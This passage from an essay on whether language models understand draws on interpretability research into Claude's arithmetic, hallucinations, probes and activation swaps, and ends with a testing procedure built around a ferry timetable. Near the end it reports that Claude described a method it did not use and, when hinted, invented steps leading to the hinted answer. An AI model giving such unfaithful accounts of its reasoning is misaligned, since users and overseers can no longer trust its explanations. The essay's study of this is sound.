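Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining different methods. One path estimates that the sum is about 92, while another works out that it ends in 5, and together they produce 95. People don't learn to add this way at school, but Block wouldn't object to that, since he thinks it would be chauvinistic to call Martians unintelligent merely because they process information differently. He objects to the look-up machine because all the thinking happened before the conversation began.

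Other combinations go wrong. Researchers found a mechanism that follows the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to its subject matter can drown it out. Beckmann and Queloz's example is that a model is less likely to accept an argument that some apples are institutions, because all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, than one that all apples are fruits, because all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the argument about institutions also assumes that apples exist.)

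Claude's made-up answers seem to have a similar cause. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and that a feature for familiar people and things switches this default off. Claude declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't know, but when researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, it replied fairly consistently that he plays chess. Claude can also make up an answer without this interference if it recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. A fluent answer may therefore show only that the name was familiar.

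This picture could explain why one model gives both good and bad answers to the ferry question. Suppose the model has a mechanism that matches the day to the right departure time, and a shortcut that uses the first time in the message. Rewording the question could strengthen one of them and change the answer. If the two are nearly balanced, sampling could produce either answer to the same question.

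The car wash results are also consistent with this, since the models' preferences looked like the sum of the effect of distance and the effect of the goal. But Li and colleagues measured only answer probabilities, so they couldn't tell whether two separate mechanisms produced these effects.

More general evidence comes from a study that sorted a model's weights by how widely the model used them. Removing weights that mattered only for particular inputs made the model worse at reciting text word for word and answering questions from memory. It largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a supplied text. Memorised material and more general skills are therefore at least partly separable.

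Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even when a model answers a wide range of questions correctly, its answers can't show whether it relies on a unifying principle or on many shallow heuristics. That seems too strong. The network that learned remainders failed on new sums while it was memorising, so its answers did give some evidence of its method. Well-chosen questions can rule out a particular shortcut, though not every one.

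They also think people deserve more trust than models because people can override their heuristics and look for simpler explanations. People don't always do this, as Wason's card task shows, but someone who gets the cards wrong can usually see why once another person explains the mistake, and can then apply the lesson to the next set. A model may correct itself within a conversation, but without a memory feature it will start the next one with the same mixture of mechanisms.

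### Problems with looking inside

Researchers may find information inside a model that the model doesn't use. Someone could work out the position of the jet streams from the numbers in a climate model, but that wouldn't mean the climate model understood jet streams. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used probes to study sums in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and found that different kinds of information about the sum became readable in a regular order from layer to layer. The paper presents this as support for a process more like computation than rote memory, at least for simple sums, but probes can show only that the information is there, not that the model uses it.

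Changing a model's internal activity is a better test, though it can also mislead. *MIB* (2025), a set of tests for methods of looking inside models, describes a search for where a Llama model represents carrying a 1. Swapping internal activity between sums seemed to locate it in the middle layers. But in these sums, the tens digit of the answer changed whenever the carry did. For example, 36 + 52 is 88, with nothing to carry, while 36 + 59 is 95. *MIB* concludes that the search had probably found the tens digit instead.

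A very strong intervention, such as setting the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, shows that the feature can control Claude's answers, but not how much it contributes to an ordinary conversation about San Francisco. Beckmann and Queloz also acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how reliably sparse autoencoders find a model's real features. Some apparent features may be statistical artefacts.

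The clearest results come from small networks with narrow tasks. Othello has 64 squares and no hidden information, and the network that learned remainders did nothing else. Even Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules were enough. Later work found similar representations of the board in larger models, and researchers have found large language models that also add by using several remainders at once. These results make it less likely that the mechanisms are unique to small networks, but they don't show that a large model has an equally tidy mechanism for timetables.

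Tracing such a mechanism is also slow. In 2025, Anthropic reported that people needed a few hours to understand the result of its method for a prompt of a few dozen words. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers. Anthropic also reported that the method captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts.

Asking the model how it reached its answer would be much easier, but its account may not match the computation. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1, which it didn't appear to have used. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own method for doing it.

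Written reasoning can have the same fault. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. But when it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to that answer. The missing trace isn't conclusive, because the method captures only a small part of the computation. The invented steps are stronger evidence of this fault, because they depended on the answer they were supposed to support.

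This means that a good explanation of a method is poor evidence that the model used it. It doesn't mean that Claude can't add. People recognise faces, though few could describe how their brains do it. An examiner learns more by asking a question whose answer follows from the explanation, such as what would happen if the timetable changed.

### A procedure for observers

Most people can't look inside the models they use, but they can ask better questions. Before starting, an observer should write down the right answers and decide how to count evasive replies. With the ferry timetable from the opening example, the questions might be:

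| Version | Change to the traveller's message | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Misses the last boat by 30 minutes |
| Reworded | The same facts in different words | Misses it by 30 minutes |
| Irrelevant sentence | A remark about sandwiches comes first | Misses it by 30 minutes |
| Different day | Today is Friday | Catches it with 30 minutes to spare |
| Different arrival | The traveller arrives at 16:15 | Catches it with 15 minutes to spare |
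| New rule | Saturday boats now leave an hour later | Catches it with 30 minutes to spare |

The procedure then has four steps.

1. *Use fresh sessions.* Ask every version several times, each time in a new chat with memory and personalisation off. If possible, request a specific version of the model so that an update or routing doesn't affect the comparison. Ten right answers out of ten are less conclusive than they look, since a model with a 74 per cent chance of being right each time would manage that about one time in 20.

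2. *Reword the question and alter the facts.* The answer should stay the same when only the wording changes, and it should change when the day or the arrival time does. A model that always warned the traveller that the boat had gone would pass the first three versions and fail the rest. Asking for the number of minutes also makes a lucky guess less likely. A model that used the weekday timetable for a 16:15 arrival on Saturday would correctly say that the traveller could catch the boat, but it would give 75 minutes to spare instead of 15.

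3. *Ask for applications as well as definitions.* The model should be able to explain how to find the last boat on a given day, then use the explanation on timetables it hasn't seen. It could also write an example of a traveller who just misses the boat and judge that example in a separate session. Cases with answers that anyone can check by arithmetic avoid the disputes over labels that affected the study of psychological biases.

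4. *Give people the same questions.* They should see the same wording and have the same choice of answers. Some should answer more than one version, to show how often individuals contradict themselves. If careful readers also get a version wrong, it may be ambiguous, and the model's mistake on it says little about what the model lacks compared with people.
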